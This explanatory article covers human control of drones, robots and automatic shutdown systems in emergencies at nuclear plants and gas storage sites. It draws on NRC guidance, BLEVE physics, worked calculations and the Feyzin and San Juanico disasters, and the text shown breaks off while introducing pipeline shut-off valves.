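# Human control and unmanned systems in emergencies at nuclear plants and gas storage sites

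## Sites, roles and degrees of human control

An unmanned system is a drone, ground robot or vehicle with nobody aboard, whether a person operates it remotely or it acts by itself. Plant operators and fire services send these machines where heat, blast, toxic gas or radiation would injure a person, for example into a damaged reactor building or up to a leaking tank. The decisions left to people vary with the site, the job and the stage of the job.

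### The sites

A nuclear power plant produces heat by fission in a reactor core and carries it away with water or another coolant. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep producing heat, about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and around 1 percent hours later. The core therefore needs cooling long after shutdown, as does spent fuel in storage pools. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The radiation then limits how long people can work near the damage and degrades robots' electronics.

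Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) is propane, butane or a mixture of the two. It turns liquid at ordinary temperatures under moderate pressure, so operators store it in steel spheres or horizontal cylinders. Leaking LPG flashes into a vapour that is heavier than air and runs along the ground into drains and hollows until it disperses or ignites. The worst case is a fire against a vessel, because the vessel can burst and its contents flash into vapour all at once. This is called a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE).

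Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is mostly methane. Operators chill it to about −162 °C, which shrinks it to roughly one six-hundredth of its volume as a gas, and store it near atmospheric pressure in large insulated tanks. Spilled LNG boils on the warm ground and forms a cold, low-lying cloud. The liquid can also make ordinary steel brittle. Firefighters usually use water first, but water warms an LNG pool and makes it boil faster.

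Underground gas storage holds natural gas under pressure in depleted oil and gas fields, in aquifers or in caverns that engineers have dissolved out of salt. The gas cannot burn in the store because there is no air there. The danger lies in the wells, compressors and pipework that bring the gas up. A damaged well can leak for weeks or months, because stopping the leak may require pumping heavy fluid down the well or drilling a second well to meet it underground. A machine at the surface can measure the leak but cannot reach its source.

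### An invented incident and its five roles

Suppose a gas detector beside a transfer pump at an LPG site passes its alarm level, and a second detector confirms the reading. Fixed logic stops the pump and closes the valves on the line before anyone in the control room has finished reading the alarm. A safety instrumented system performs this role of *detecting and shutting down*. It consists of sensors, fixed logic and valves, separate from normal control, that automatically bring a plant to a safe state.

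One valve sticks partly open. The escaping gas ignites, and a jet of flame from a pipe joint points towards the nearest sphere. The cameras show a glow, but not which joint is burning or how hot the steel is. For *scouting*, a drone takes off from the upwind side and a ground robot with a thermal camera drives in along the service road.

Water sprays have meanwhile started over the sphere, but one side stays dry, so a remote-controlled vehicle with a water cannon moves up to wet it. This is *suppression*, although the crew only cools the steel and lets the jet burn. If they put the flame out with the leak still open, gas would go on escaping unburnt and could ignite later as a cloud.

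Closing a hand valve further up the line would cut off the flame's fuel. Either a robot with an arm or two firefighters behind a curtain of water must turn the wheel. This work with valves, hoses and tools is *manipulation*. Whether to attempt it is a matter for *command*. The incident commander, who is responsible for the objectives, tactics and safety of the response, has already set the cordon, accepted the risk of keeping a crew within reach of the sphere, and decided which sign would make her pull everyone back. She sends the robot. It closes the valve at twenty to four, the flame shrinks and goes out, and the steel cools. The site is stable once the detectors have read clear for an hour.

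The other sites involve the same roles in different proportions. Shutting down a reactor takes seconds and cooling it takes days, while manipulation at an underground store may take months.

### Degrees of control

Control of unmanned systems ranges from teleoperation, in which a person controls every movement of the machine from a distance, to full autonomy. Deakin University's *Automation framework* (2018) counts 19 levels across the published scales, although a single scale typically has no more than ten. Much of the range between them is supervised autonomy, in which a person sets the goal and the machine works out and performs the steps.

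*Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) uses air defence systems to illustrate the distinction that matters most in an emergency, between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a *human in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a person's decision. The Patriot missile system can select a target by rules people have set, but it does not fire until an operator confirms. With a *human on the loop*, the machine carries out the task while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx naval gun, once active, finds, tracks and engages a threat by itself, and the supervisor has an abort button. A water cannon could work either way, by aiming at a hot spot and waiting for a keystroke or by spraying immediately.

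If the person does nothing, because she is busy, has misread the screen or has lost the radio link, a machine with a human in the loop does not act, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Designers therefore have to choose a safe default, such as stopping, holding position or returning, for when the link or the supervisor fails. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and signals drop out. Its default is to retrace its path and land. Its developers still had to analyse that default for hazards of its own, including collision and, at worst, fire or explosion, and they tested it in the laboratory and in simulation. The same caution is needed at a gas site, since a returning drone may cross the vapour cloud.

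Nuclear engineers use a coarser, five-level scale, which appears in NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use this document to review how well a plant's design suits the people who run it. The table applies the scale to the water spray in the invented incident.

| Level | Division of work | Water spray over a heated sphere |
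|---|---|---|
| Manual control | People perform the function | An operator opens the valve and sets the flow |
| Shared operation | Automation performs some parts, people the others | The operator opens the valve and a controller holds the flow steady |
| Operation by consent | Automation takes over when people direct it to, under close supervision | The controller proposes spraying and starts when the operator agrees |
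| Operation by exception | Automation runs the function except in predefined circumstances that need a person | The spray starts at a set temperature; the operator takes over if water pressure drops |
| Fully automatic | Automation performs the function | The spray starts, adjusts and stops by itself |

Authors use "by exception" in different ways. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews literature in which the term describes a machine that acts, informs the operator and leaves a limited time to intervene. In that usage the operator has to notice that something is wrong, whereas under the NRC's definition the designers have listed the exceptions beforehand.

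### Four stages of a task

A single level of automation for a whole robot doesn't show how human control differs between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

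The ground robot at the LPG site drives its route and records temperatures and gas readings with nobody at the controls. Software turns the readings into a map and marks the hottest plate, which an operator then checks. Only the commander can decide to close the hand valve. When the robot reaches the valve's wheel, a person at a console moves its arm joint by joint. The robot is therefore autonomous when gathering information and teleoperated when acting, a difference that the label "semi-autonomous" would hide.

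Some evidence suggests that automation affects the stages differently. In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) found in the literature that more automation improves system performance for many mental operations but worsens it for some, including decision-making. At every stage, operators also tend to monitor less as automation increases, which makes them less able to take over after a failure.

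It is less certain how far such findings apply in a real emergency. Replying to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match real-life observation. The four stages are perhaps more useful for describing a machine precisely than for predicting what a tired crew will do with it.

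### Function allocation

Designers use function allocation to divide a system's work between people and machines. Its best-known tool is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. According to the list, as Dickerson and colleagues reproduce it, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once.

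Parts of the list are out of date. An infrared camera can show a propane leak that no eye would detect, and nobody would now say that people store facts better than machines do. Dickerson and colleagues, who work at the NRC, also object that the list gives designers no systematic way to divide functions in a complex system, where people and machines usually share a task. That objection would hold even if every entry were still true. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. For example, a firefighter who hands the hose to a robot must now judge from a video picture whether the water is reaching its target, and notice when the picture has frozen.

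NUREG-0711 prescribes a procedure that deals with some of this. Designers start from a goal such as safety and break it down into functions, processes, systems and components, if necessary as far as a single relief valve. For each high-level function, they state what would show that it is needed, is available, is running, is achieving its purpose and can stop. For the water spray, flow in the pipe would show that it is running, but only falling steel temperature would show that it is achieving its purpose. Designers then choose a level of automation and give their reasons.

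The NRC accepts that a function may be automated because it requires a very fast response, frequent repetition or very precise control. It gives the example of an action needed within seconds of a pump failure, which operators would be unlikely to recognise and perform in time. A function should stay with people when it depends on their knowledge and judgement, or when doing it prevents boredom or maintains their situation awareness, meaning their ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next. Designers must count monitoring the automation and taking over from it among people's duties. They must then consider each person's duties together, since tasks that are reasonable individually may interfere with each other.

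Dickerson and colleagues work through the rupture of a tube in a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water into steam. The reactor will probably shut down automatically; if it does not, the operator shuts it down. The operator then follows written procedures to isolate the damaged generator, cutting off its main feedwater, closing its steam valves and redirecting auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Automation could take over these steps and free the operator for harder decisions. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling it. Fitts's two columns, for people and machines, do not cover work done by a physical process.

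New reactors will rely more on such features. The NRC published Part 53, its optional licensing route for advanced designs, in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Its section on staff, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors engineering. The NRC's advice on allocation is much older. The current revision of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, and its technical basis is two reports from 1982 and 1983.

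To learn whether later research would change the advice, Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop. Nearly all of them reserved high-risk decisions for people, and most recommended a moderate level of automation. They also preferred variable autonomy to a fixed division of control. Under variable autonomy, control can shift between person and machine during a mission.

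This agreement carries less weight than the count suggests. The review has not been peer reviewed, about 39 percent of its sources were purely qualitative, and its publication counts run only to the early 2020s. More importantly, the review attributes the consensus on human decisions to current machines' inability to exercise judgement. That may be correct, but the same kind of reason no longer holds for other entries on Fitts's list.

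### Time, reversibility and foresight

Some grounds for allocating a task depend more on the emergency than on the current state of technology. One is the time available before escalation, when an incident spreads to new equipment or changes into a more dangerous form. Detection, communication, decision and action must all fit within this time. For important human actions at a nuclear plant, the NRC asks designers to calculate the time available based on how the plant behaves, and the time required based on the steps operators actually take, including diagnosis. Designers then add a margin to the time required. If the total exceeds the time available, a human in the loop is not a real option.

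Another consideration is whether the action can be undone. The NRC does not list this among its reasons for or against automating, but it determines how useful a supervisor's veto is. An operator can stop a spray that started needlessly or reopen a valve that closed on a false alarm, with some loss of production. No one can recover gas that has been vented or remove water that has entered an LNG pool.

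Whether anyone foresaw the situation also matters. Fixed logic reflects what its designers expected, and Oxstrand and colleagues note that designers cannot predict every condition a plant will meet. A few papers in Dickerson's review therefore leave highly uncertain or complex tasks to people. This does not guarantee a good result, because an unexpected condition that the automation cannot handle may also impair the operator's situation awareness, as Oxstrand and colleagues observe.

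Automatic logic was the right choice for closing the line valves at the LPG site, because the action was urgent, reversible and foreseen. The scouting flight suited supervised autonomy with a safe default, because there were minutes to decide and the flight could be called off. Sending two firefighters to the hand valve was a decision for a commander, because it would have been irreversible, no procedure quite matched the situation, and there was time to think. The hard case is an irreversible action that must be taken within seconds in circumstances nobody foresaw. A person in the loop is too slow and a fixed rule may be wrong, so the only good remedies are to isolate the leak sooner or move people back while there is still time to choose.

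## How a fire or leak grows and how long that leaves to decide

An emergency response has to take effect before the incident escalates. If working out what is happening counts as a step of its own, the response can succeed only if

detection + communication + understanding + decision + action < time to escalation

The time available depends on the physics of the hazard, and ranges from about a minute for some tanks in a fire to hours for a reactor that has lost its cooling. A crew near the hazard also needs part of that time to get away. If a tank will burst in ten minutes and the crew needs four to reach a safe distance, the order to leave must come within the first six minutes. No one can tell the commander beforehand exactly how long the tank will last.

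### How fire bursts an LPG vessel

Propane in a closed vessel at 15 °C is at about seven times atmospheric pressure. A jet fire, the flame of gas escaping under pressure, heats the vessel wall unevenly. Below the liquid level, the boiling propane carries heat away and the steel stays fairly cool. Above it, the wall touches only vapour, which removes heat poorly. This part of the wall can reach 600 °C within minutes, and at that temperature ordinary steel has lost more than half its strength. The liquid also warms, so the pressure rises while the wall weakens. The vessel bursts when the wall can no longer hold the pressure.

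A relief valve opens at a set pressure and lets vapour out, which limits the load on the wall but does not cool the steel. A vessel can therefore burst even when its relief valve works as designed. Venting can also make the vessel burst sooner. *Identify and manage Boiling Liquid Expanding Vapour Explosion (BLEVE) situations*, guidance from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, explains that the outflow lowers the liquid level and so enlarges the dry area of the wall.

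When the vessel's wall tears, the pressure drops immediately, leaving the liquid far above its boiling point (−42 °C for propane), and part of it flashes into vapour. *Analysis of the LPG incident in San Juan Ixhuatepec, Mexico City* (Pietersen, 1985), a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that about 35 percent of the propane flashed when a road tanker burst at Tewksbury, Massachusetts, in 1972. The rest flew out as burning and unburnt liquid. A burst also produces a blast wave, a fireball and steel fragments, any of which can damage the next vessel. Pietersen calculated that fragments travel much faster than needed to pierce a neighbouring tank.

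How soon a tank bursts depends heavily on where the flame touches it. Pietersen puts the time at minutes if the flame hits the dry wall above the liquid. A fire underneath, against the wetted wall, may take hours, because the liquid must first boil away through the relief valve until the flame can reach dry steel.

### Vapour clouds and LNG

Gas that does not ignite at once mixes with air and drifts. Propane burns at concentrations of roughly 2 to 10 percent in air and methane at roughly 5 to 15 percent, so the core of a cloud is too rich to burn and the edge is too thin. Pietersen calculated that a broken four-inch LPG pipe in cold, nearly still weather would produce a flammable cloud reaching at least 200 metres from the break.

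On open ground, the flame usually crosses such a cloud as a flash fire. An analysis of about 165 vapour cloud explosions, cited by Pietersen, found that people inside the cloud had little chance of surviving, although the passing flame left most houses standing. A damaging blast needs walls, pipe racks or other obstacles. The burning gas expands and pushes unburnt gas ahead of it, and the obstacles make that flow turbulent. Turbulence stretches and wrinkles the flame, which then burns more gas per second and pushes the unburnt gas harder. If the flame becomes fast enough, the pressure cannot disperse ahead of it and a blast wave forms. The same quantity of gas may therefore do little structural damage over a field but wreck a pumping area crowded with equipment.

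Spilled LNG adds a stage, because the liquid has to boil before it can burn. It boils violently on warm ground, then more slowly as the ground freezes. On open water the boiling stays fast, because circulating water keeps supplying heat. Moisture in the air condenses into a white fog around the cold vapour, but the edge of the fog is only a rough guide to where the gas will burn. If the cloud ignites, the flame travels back to the spill and becomes a pool fire, whose heat speeds up the boiling.

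A large LNG tank is much less likely than an LPG sphere to burst under pressure, because it stores its liquid near atmospheric pressure behind thick insulation. The urgent period at an LNG site is usually between spill and ignition. In a wind of 2 metres a second, vapour travels 200 metres in less than two minutes.

### A jet fire that doubles

Engineers can estimate the heat reaching a crew by treating the flame as a single point that radiates equally in all directions:

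q = χ · m · ΔHc / (4πR²)

Here q is the heat arriving on each square metre, χ is the fraction of the fire's heat that leaves as radiation, m is the mass of fuel burning each second, ΔHc is the heat released per kilogram, and R is the distance from the flame. The radiation spreads over a sphere of radius R, which has area 4πR².

A propane jet burning at 10 kilograms a second, with 46 megajoules in each kilogram, produces 460 megawatts. If 30 percent of the heat is radiated, that is 138 megawatts. A common planning limit for short tasks in protective clothing is a q of 5 kilowatts per square metre, about five times strong midday sunshine. The radiation falls to that level about 47 metres from the fire. A crew working at 50 metres receives about 4.4 kilowatts per square metre, just below the limit.

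A second fitting fails and the flow doubles to 20 kilograms a second. The limit moves out to about 66 metres, since the distance grows with the square root of the flow. The crew, still in the same place, now receives 8.8 kilowatts per square metre and has to cover 16 metres to get clear. That takes about ten seconds at a brisk walk, which leaves no time for a radio exchange with a command post. The crew needs either a standing order to leave or a starting position further back.

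The formula gives only a first estimate. It treats the flame as a point, but a propane jet of this size is tens of metres long, which makes that a poor approximation at 50 metres, and wind can lean the flame towards the crew. The formula also does not account for a tank bursting, and a crew outside the heat limit may still be well within reach of a BLEVE. At San Juanico, the Mexican disaster that Pietersen investigated, most of the dead lay within 300 metres of the centre of the storage area, but one tank landed 1,200 metres away.

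### A reactor that boils dry

A reactor leaves more time to decide, and that time can be calculated more reliably. Suppose a plant produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 1 percent of that, or 30 megawatts. It takes 2.26 megajoules to turn a kilogram of boiling water into steam at atmospheric pressure, so the fuel would boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second, or 48 tonnes an hour.

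If 100 tonnes of water stand above the fuel and none is added, the water boils down to the top of the fuel in about two hours. A day after shutdown, the heat has fallen to around half a percent of full power, and the same water lasts about four hours. These are round numbers for a hypothetical plant. At high pressure, each kilogram of water takes less heat to boil, so the level drops faster, and a leak shortens the time further.

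Steam cools the exposed fuel much less well than water. The fuel's metal casing, usually a zirconium alloy, heats up and starts to react with the steam. Above roughly 1,200 °C, that reaction gives off enough heat to speed itself up, and the fuel itself can then melt. The reaction also releases hydrogen, which exploded in reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011.

One fire engine can easily pump thirteen litres a second. But the crew has to connect it to the reactor, and someone has to lower the reactor's pressure until the pump can push water in. Most of the available time goes on reaching valves and connections, possibly in darkness and high radiation. Operators can calculate when the water will run out if they know its level, but a fire commander facing a burning sphere can't make a comparable calculation because nobody knows the temperature of the sphere's wall.

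### Feyzin, 1966

Before dawn on 4 January 1966, three men went to take a propane sample from the bottom of a storage sphere at the Feyzin refinery, south of Lyon. According to the 1971 appeal court findings, reproduced in Lagadec's *Le risque technologique majeur*, the operator opened the two drain valves in the wrong order at 6.40. Propane burst out, ice formed on the fittings, and he could not close the valves again. About 3.3 cubic metres of gas, or some 6 kilograms, escaped each second. Employees had complained about these valves before, and two earlier leaks had ended without disaster partly because the wind was favourable.

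The first steps of the response went badly. *Refinery fire at Feyzin. 4th January 1966*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, attributes a ten-minute delay in raising the alarm to the operator walking 800 metres because he was afraid to use the telephone or start his truck. According to the court, his two companions did telephone, but nobody thought to call the public fire brigade or the police. At about 7.15 a car on a nearby road ignited the cloud. A bar owner made the first call to the Lyon brigade, although the refinery had a direct line, and the first crew arrived at 7.33.

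By then the refinery's own firefighters had opened the cooling sprays on all eight spheres. The sprays needed 1,128 cubic metres of water an hour, but the network was designed for 800, so the pressure fell. Crews had to move dangerously close for their hoses to reach the tops of the spheres. A pumping vehicle sent to the canal for more water sank into the ground and took about twenty minutes to free. Fordham, a British fire chief, adds in his report *The Disaster at Feyzin* that the sprays on the burning sphere were already out of action. After failing to put out the fire with foam, the crews concentrated on cooling the neighbouring spheres.

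At 7.45 the burning sphere's relief valve opened, and the escaping gas made a flame about ten metres high. Some refinery managers found this reassuring and told the fire commander that the sphere would now empty itself. The court's figures suggest it would have emptied far too slowly. The sphere had held 693 cubic metres of propane that morning, roughly 350 tonnes, and its relief valves could pass 73 tonnes an hour. Even at that rate, and with the drain still leaking, it would have taken nearly four hours to empty, and the dry part of its wall would have kept growing throughout.

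Some of the rescuers were uneasy because the flames and the noise kept increasing. One commander had his men fix their hoses in position and step back, leaving the equipment to work without people. But about 170 people, including employees of neighbouring plants and spectators, were still in the storage area when the sphere burst at 8.45. The first crew had been there for 72 minutes. Seventeen rescuers died, as did the driver whose car had ignited the gas. The court counted 84 injured. *Propane Storage Sphere Rupture* (Marsh, 2023) gives the same figure, while HSE gives 81. HSE also places the burst about 90 minutes after the leak began, but by the court's times it came 90 minutes after ignition and two hours after the leak began.

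A second sphere burst at 9.45. The survivors had withdrawn, and it hurt nobody.

The people at Feyzin had enough time to leave, but they did not understand what the relief valve's flame meant. It would be unfair to judge the commanders by what every fire officer now learns. Kobayashi and Tamura, in *Explosion and fire of LPG tanks*, an entry in a Japanese database of failures, point out that this knowledge did not exist then and that Feyzin prompted much of the research on BLEVEs.

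### San Juanico, 1984

The state oil company Pemex stored LPG in six spheres and 48 cylinders at San Juan Ixhuatepec, or San Juanico, on the northern edge of Mexico City. The nearest houses stood about 130 metres from the tanks. According to HSE's *PEMEX LPG Terminal, Mexico City, Mexico. 19th November 1984*, a pipe ruptured at about 5.35 a.m. Operators saw the pressure drop but could not identify the cause, and the site had no gas detectors. Gas leaked for five to ten minutes and formed a cloud about 200 metres long, which a flame on the site then ignited. Nobody pressed the emergency shutdown button until a late stage.

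A university seismograph 25 kilometres away registered a first disturbance 52 seconds after 5.44 and a much stronger one 69 seconds later. Pietersen takes the first to be the cloud igniting and the second to be a BLEVE, probably of two of the smaller spheres, which were missing when firefighters arrived. The link between the second tremor and those spheres is inferred, but well supported.

Sixty-nine seconds is very short for a fire to burst a sound vessel. Pietersen suggests that flame struck the dry wall of a vessel already weakened by overfilling and excess pressure. However, HSE reports that the four smaller spheres were only half full. That fits poorly with overfilling, but it would have left a large area of dry wall exposed.

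According to Pietersen, the emergency services reached the scene after 30 to 45 minutes. The seismograph registered seven more disturbances up to 7.01 a.m., and one of the strongest, at 6.54 a.m., drove back working crews. They had approached cautiously from the outside, and no firefighter died. About 500 residents were killed, most of them within 300 metres and many still asleep. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives an official toll of 542 dead and 4,248 injured, while Pietersen puts the injured at about 7,000.

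No fire brigade could have arrived between ignition and the first burst. The time to act was before ignition, while gas was escaping and the operators were trying to work out why the pressure reading was falling. HSE judges that better gas detection and isolation could have averted the disaster, which is an argument for automatic shutdown.

Feyzin and San Juanico are near opposite ends of a wide range of times. The times in the table come from Pietersen's review of earlier fires, except for the Feyzin figure.

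| Fire | What burst first | Time after ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alfaques, Spain, 1978 | Road tanker | About 1 minute |
| San Juanico, 1984 | Probably two spheres | 69 seconds |
| Port Newark, US, 1951 | Storage cylinder | 3 minutes |
| Texas City, US, 1978 | Sphere | Under 5 minutes |
| Montreal, Canada, 1957 | Sphere, which split open | 10 minutes |
| Tewksbury, US, 1972 | Road tanker | 18 minutes |
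| Feyzin, 1966 | Sphere | 90 minutes |

The list contains only vessels that failed, so a commander cannot use it to estimate how likely a burst is. It does show that a tank that has survived twenty minutes of fire may still burst.

### Warning signs and how far to trust them

*Propane tank hazards*, from the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), tells firefighters to move at least 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) away immediately if they hear the sound of a venting safety device rising or see a tank discolour or deform. A rising sound suggests that gas is leaving faster because the pressure is climbing, and discoloured or bulging steel has already become very hot or begun to yield. The absence of these signs does not show that it is safe to stay, because smoke, flame or darkness may hide the hottest steel, and a weakened tank may burst before anyone is near enough to look.

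A flame at the relief valve is easier to see but is a poorer guide to timing. At Feyzin the sphere burst an hour after the valve opened. At a farm in Albert City, Iowa, in April 1998, firefighters found an 18,000-gallon propane tank on fire and venting. Fire Engineering's *NIOSH issues recommendations for propane tank fires* recounts that they decided to let the tank burn itself out because it was venting, and sprayed the buildings beside it, but the tank exploded about eight minutes after they arrived. The US Chemical Safety Board's digest, *Herrig Brothers Propane Tank Explosion*, puts the explosion seven minutes after spraying began. Fragments killed two firefighters about 32 metres away. The crew at Feyzin, 32 years earlier, had also treated a working relief valve as a reason to stay. NFCC notes that most BLEVEs caused by flame happen with half to three-quarters of the liquid still in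 the container, so a crew that waits for the tank to empty stays through the dangerous period.

The signs also do not show how violently a vessel will fail. At Feyzin, three spheres split at the top after the first two had exploded, and at San Juanico the two largest spheres survived the fire without bursting into fragments.

Instruments help if they measure the right thing. In May 2026 a tank of methyl methacrylate, a liquid used to make plastics, overheated at an aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California. The danger came from a chemical reaction that sped up as it produced heat, not from a fire under the tank, but the commander faced the same uncertainty. "This thing is going to fail, and we don't know when," he said on the Friday, as WSOC-TV's *40,000 people under evacuation orders for a chemical tank leak* reported. Later that day he announced that cooling was working and the temperature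 was down to about 61 °F (16 °C), according to TAG24's *Thousands evacuated around leaking California chemical tank amid explosion risk*. Overnight a team went close enough to read the tank's own gauge. Khaleej Times' *Temperature rises in tank of toxic chemicals at risk of exploding* (2026) reported that it showed 90 °F (32 °C), up from 77 °F on Friday morning, and was rising by about a degree an hour.

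The hopeful figure had misrepresented the trend, and people had to enter the danger zone to correct it. Even the gauge readings could not show how much time was left, because such a reaction speeds up as it warms, so a steady rise of one degree an hour might not continue. On the Sunday, officials found what appeared to be a crack in the tank, and Hews (2026), in *Reports*, relayed the news that the explosion threat was over. By then the evacuation had displaced 50,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry was warned for years about chemical 'runaway' dangers* (2026).

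NFCC advises that there is no safe period for an LPG tank in direct flame, and that without adequate cooling, crews should expect it to burst at any time. A commander who accepts this will decide when to withdraw based on whether flame is touching the tank and water is covering it, without waiting for the steel to change colour. After the Albert City explosion, CSB advised in *Explosión en Tanque de Gas Propano de Herrig Brothers* that where a BLEVE is possible, the best response may be to retreat to a safe distance and rely on firefighting equipment that nobody has to stand beside.

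## Automatic shutdown and isolation

Engineers automated the fastest protective actions long before anyone sent robots to fires, because these actions have to happen before people can respond. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, had a safety rod that dropped automatically when radiation passed a set level. But every false alarm causes some disruption. On the morning of the reactor's first run, the rod dropped because the team had set the level too low, and Fermi stopped work for lunch.

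### From sensor to valve

A reactor trip is the rapid insertion of the control rods. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, sensors measure the neutrons leaving the core, which indicate its power, and the temperature, pressure and flow of the coolant. Each important quantity typically has four sensors with separate cables and power supplies. A comparator checks every reading against a fixed limit. If two of the four readings cross the limit, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnetic latches that hold the rods above the core. The rods fall in two or three seconds. The trip does not require any equipment to start up, and a power cut also releases the rods.

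The fuel still needs cooling after a trip, so other automatic logic starts emergency pumps if the plant is losing coolant. In most existing plants those pumps need electricity. At Fukushima the reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, but the cores melted because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling them.

An emergency shutdown at a gas plant follows a similar path. Detectors near a pump measure gas as a percentage of the lowest concentration that can burn. In a common arrangement, one detector reading 20 percent sounds an alarm, and two detectors reading a higher level start the shutdown. A logic solver, a computer reserved for this job, stops the pump and cuts the current to a small solenoid valve, which has been keeping compressed air on the main isolation valve to hold it open against a spring. Without current, the solenoid valve releases the air and the spring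 closes the main valve. A large valve may take ten seconds or more to close, partly because stopping a liquid abruptly sends a damaging pressure surge along the pipe. Some plants then release the remaining gas to a flare automatically, while others leave that step to an operator.

### How often the protection fails

An isolation valve may stand open for months and seize in that position without anyone noticing. Suppose such hidden failures occur at a rate λ, and a test every T hours finds and repairs them. The chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is about λt, as long as that number is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half of λT:

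PFDavg ≈ λT / 2

PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand. With a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.0044, or one failure in 228 demands. That is within the 0.001 to 0.01 range for safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades in the international standards.

The test interval matters as much as the quality of the valve. PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, quotes a maintenance requirement that allows up to 15 months between inspections. At the same failure rate, that interval gives about 0.0055. A test is also useful only for the faults it can detect. PHMSA's *LPAC Valve Rule Final Vote Slides* (2020) record an advisory committee's view that closing a manual valve a quarter of the way is enough for a timed drill. Partial closure shows that the valve can move and avoids interrupting service to customers, but it can't show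 that the valve would seal.

Extra sensors reduce missed leaks or false trips, depending on how many must signal a leak to trigger a shutdown. The table uses the same λ and yearly test for each sensor. It also assumes that each sensor gives a false signal about once in 11 years and that technicians repair the sensor within a day.

| Arrangement | Average chance of missing a real leak | Average time between false trips |
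|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 11 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.00003 | 6 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.009 | Over 20,000 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.00008 | About 8,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses a leak only if two sensors have failed. Each of the three possible pairs has a probability of (λt)² of having failed by time t, so the average probability of a missed leak over the test interval T is (λT)². The arrangement is popular because it limits both missed leaks and false shutdowns. A technician can also take one sensor out for testing while the other two keep operating.

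The 8,000-year figure is unreliable because the calculation treats failures as independent. In practice, a technician may calibrate all three detectors with the wrong gas, or one fire may burn through all their cables. If only 5 percent of hidden failures are common-cause failures like these, which affect every detector together, they add 0.05 × 0.0044, or about 0.0002, to the chance of missing a leak, nearly three times the figure for independent failures. Adding a fourth identical detector barely reduces this risk, but adding a different kind of detector on a separate cable route may help.

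With three detectors and a single valve, the combined probability of failure on demand is about 0.0047, nearly all of it from the valve. The valve that stuck in the invented LPG incident was therefore the part most likely to fail. Plants that need better performance fit two valves in series, so that either can stop the flow.

False trips cause problems besides lost production. A large reactor that stays off for a day loses about 24 million kilowatt-hours, and every unplanned trip also puts demands on the cooling systems. When a utility cuts off gas to a town, its crews may have to visit every home before restoring supply, because gas flowing to an unlit appliance is dangerous. Staff who have seen many false trips are tempted to bypass the detector responsible.

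### The first half hour at a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers assume in their safety analysis that operators will take no useful action at first. British guidance calls for automatic protection against faults that need a response within about 30 minutes, and German rules use the same period. The United States has no single figure, and designers there can count on earlier operator action if the NRC accepts the comparison between the time available and the time required.

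The period is a test of the design, and operators may still act during it. If analysis of the design shows that the plant stays safe with nobody touching the controls, a crew can spend twenty minutes working out what has happened without causing harm. Some newer designs allow much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool the core for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

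Estimates of human error make half an hour a reasonable figure. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Swain and Guttmann estimated that a control-room crew had about a one in ten chance of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event within ten minutes, one in a hundred within twenty minutes and one in a thousand within thirty. On these figures, a crew with ten minutes is over twenty times likelier to fail than the single valve tested yearly, but a crew with thirty minutes is more reliable than the valve. The estimates rest largely on expert judgement, so the point at which the crew becomes more reliable could easily be ten minutes earlier or later.

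Early diagnosis is difficult partly because a serious fault sets off so many alarms. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that alarm flooding has troubled the process industries for decades and that operators often read alarms as a pattern. That works for faults whose pattern they have seen before.

### Shut-off valves on gas pipelines

Gas pipelines never had an equivalent rule. On 9 September 2010, at about 6.11 p.m., a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents.

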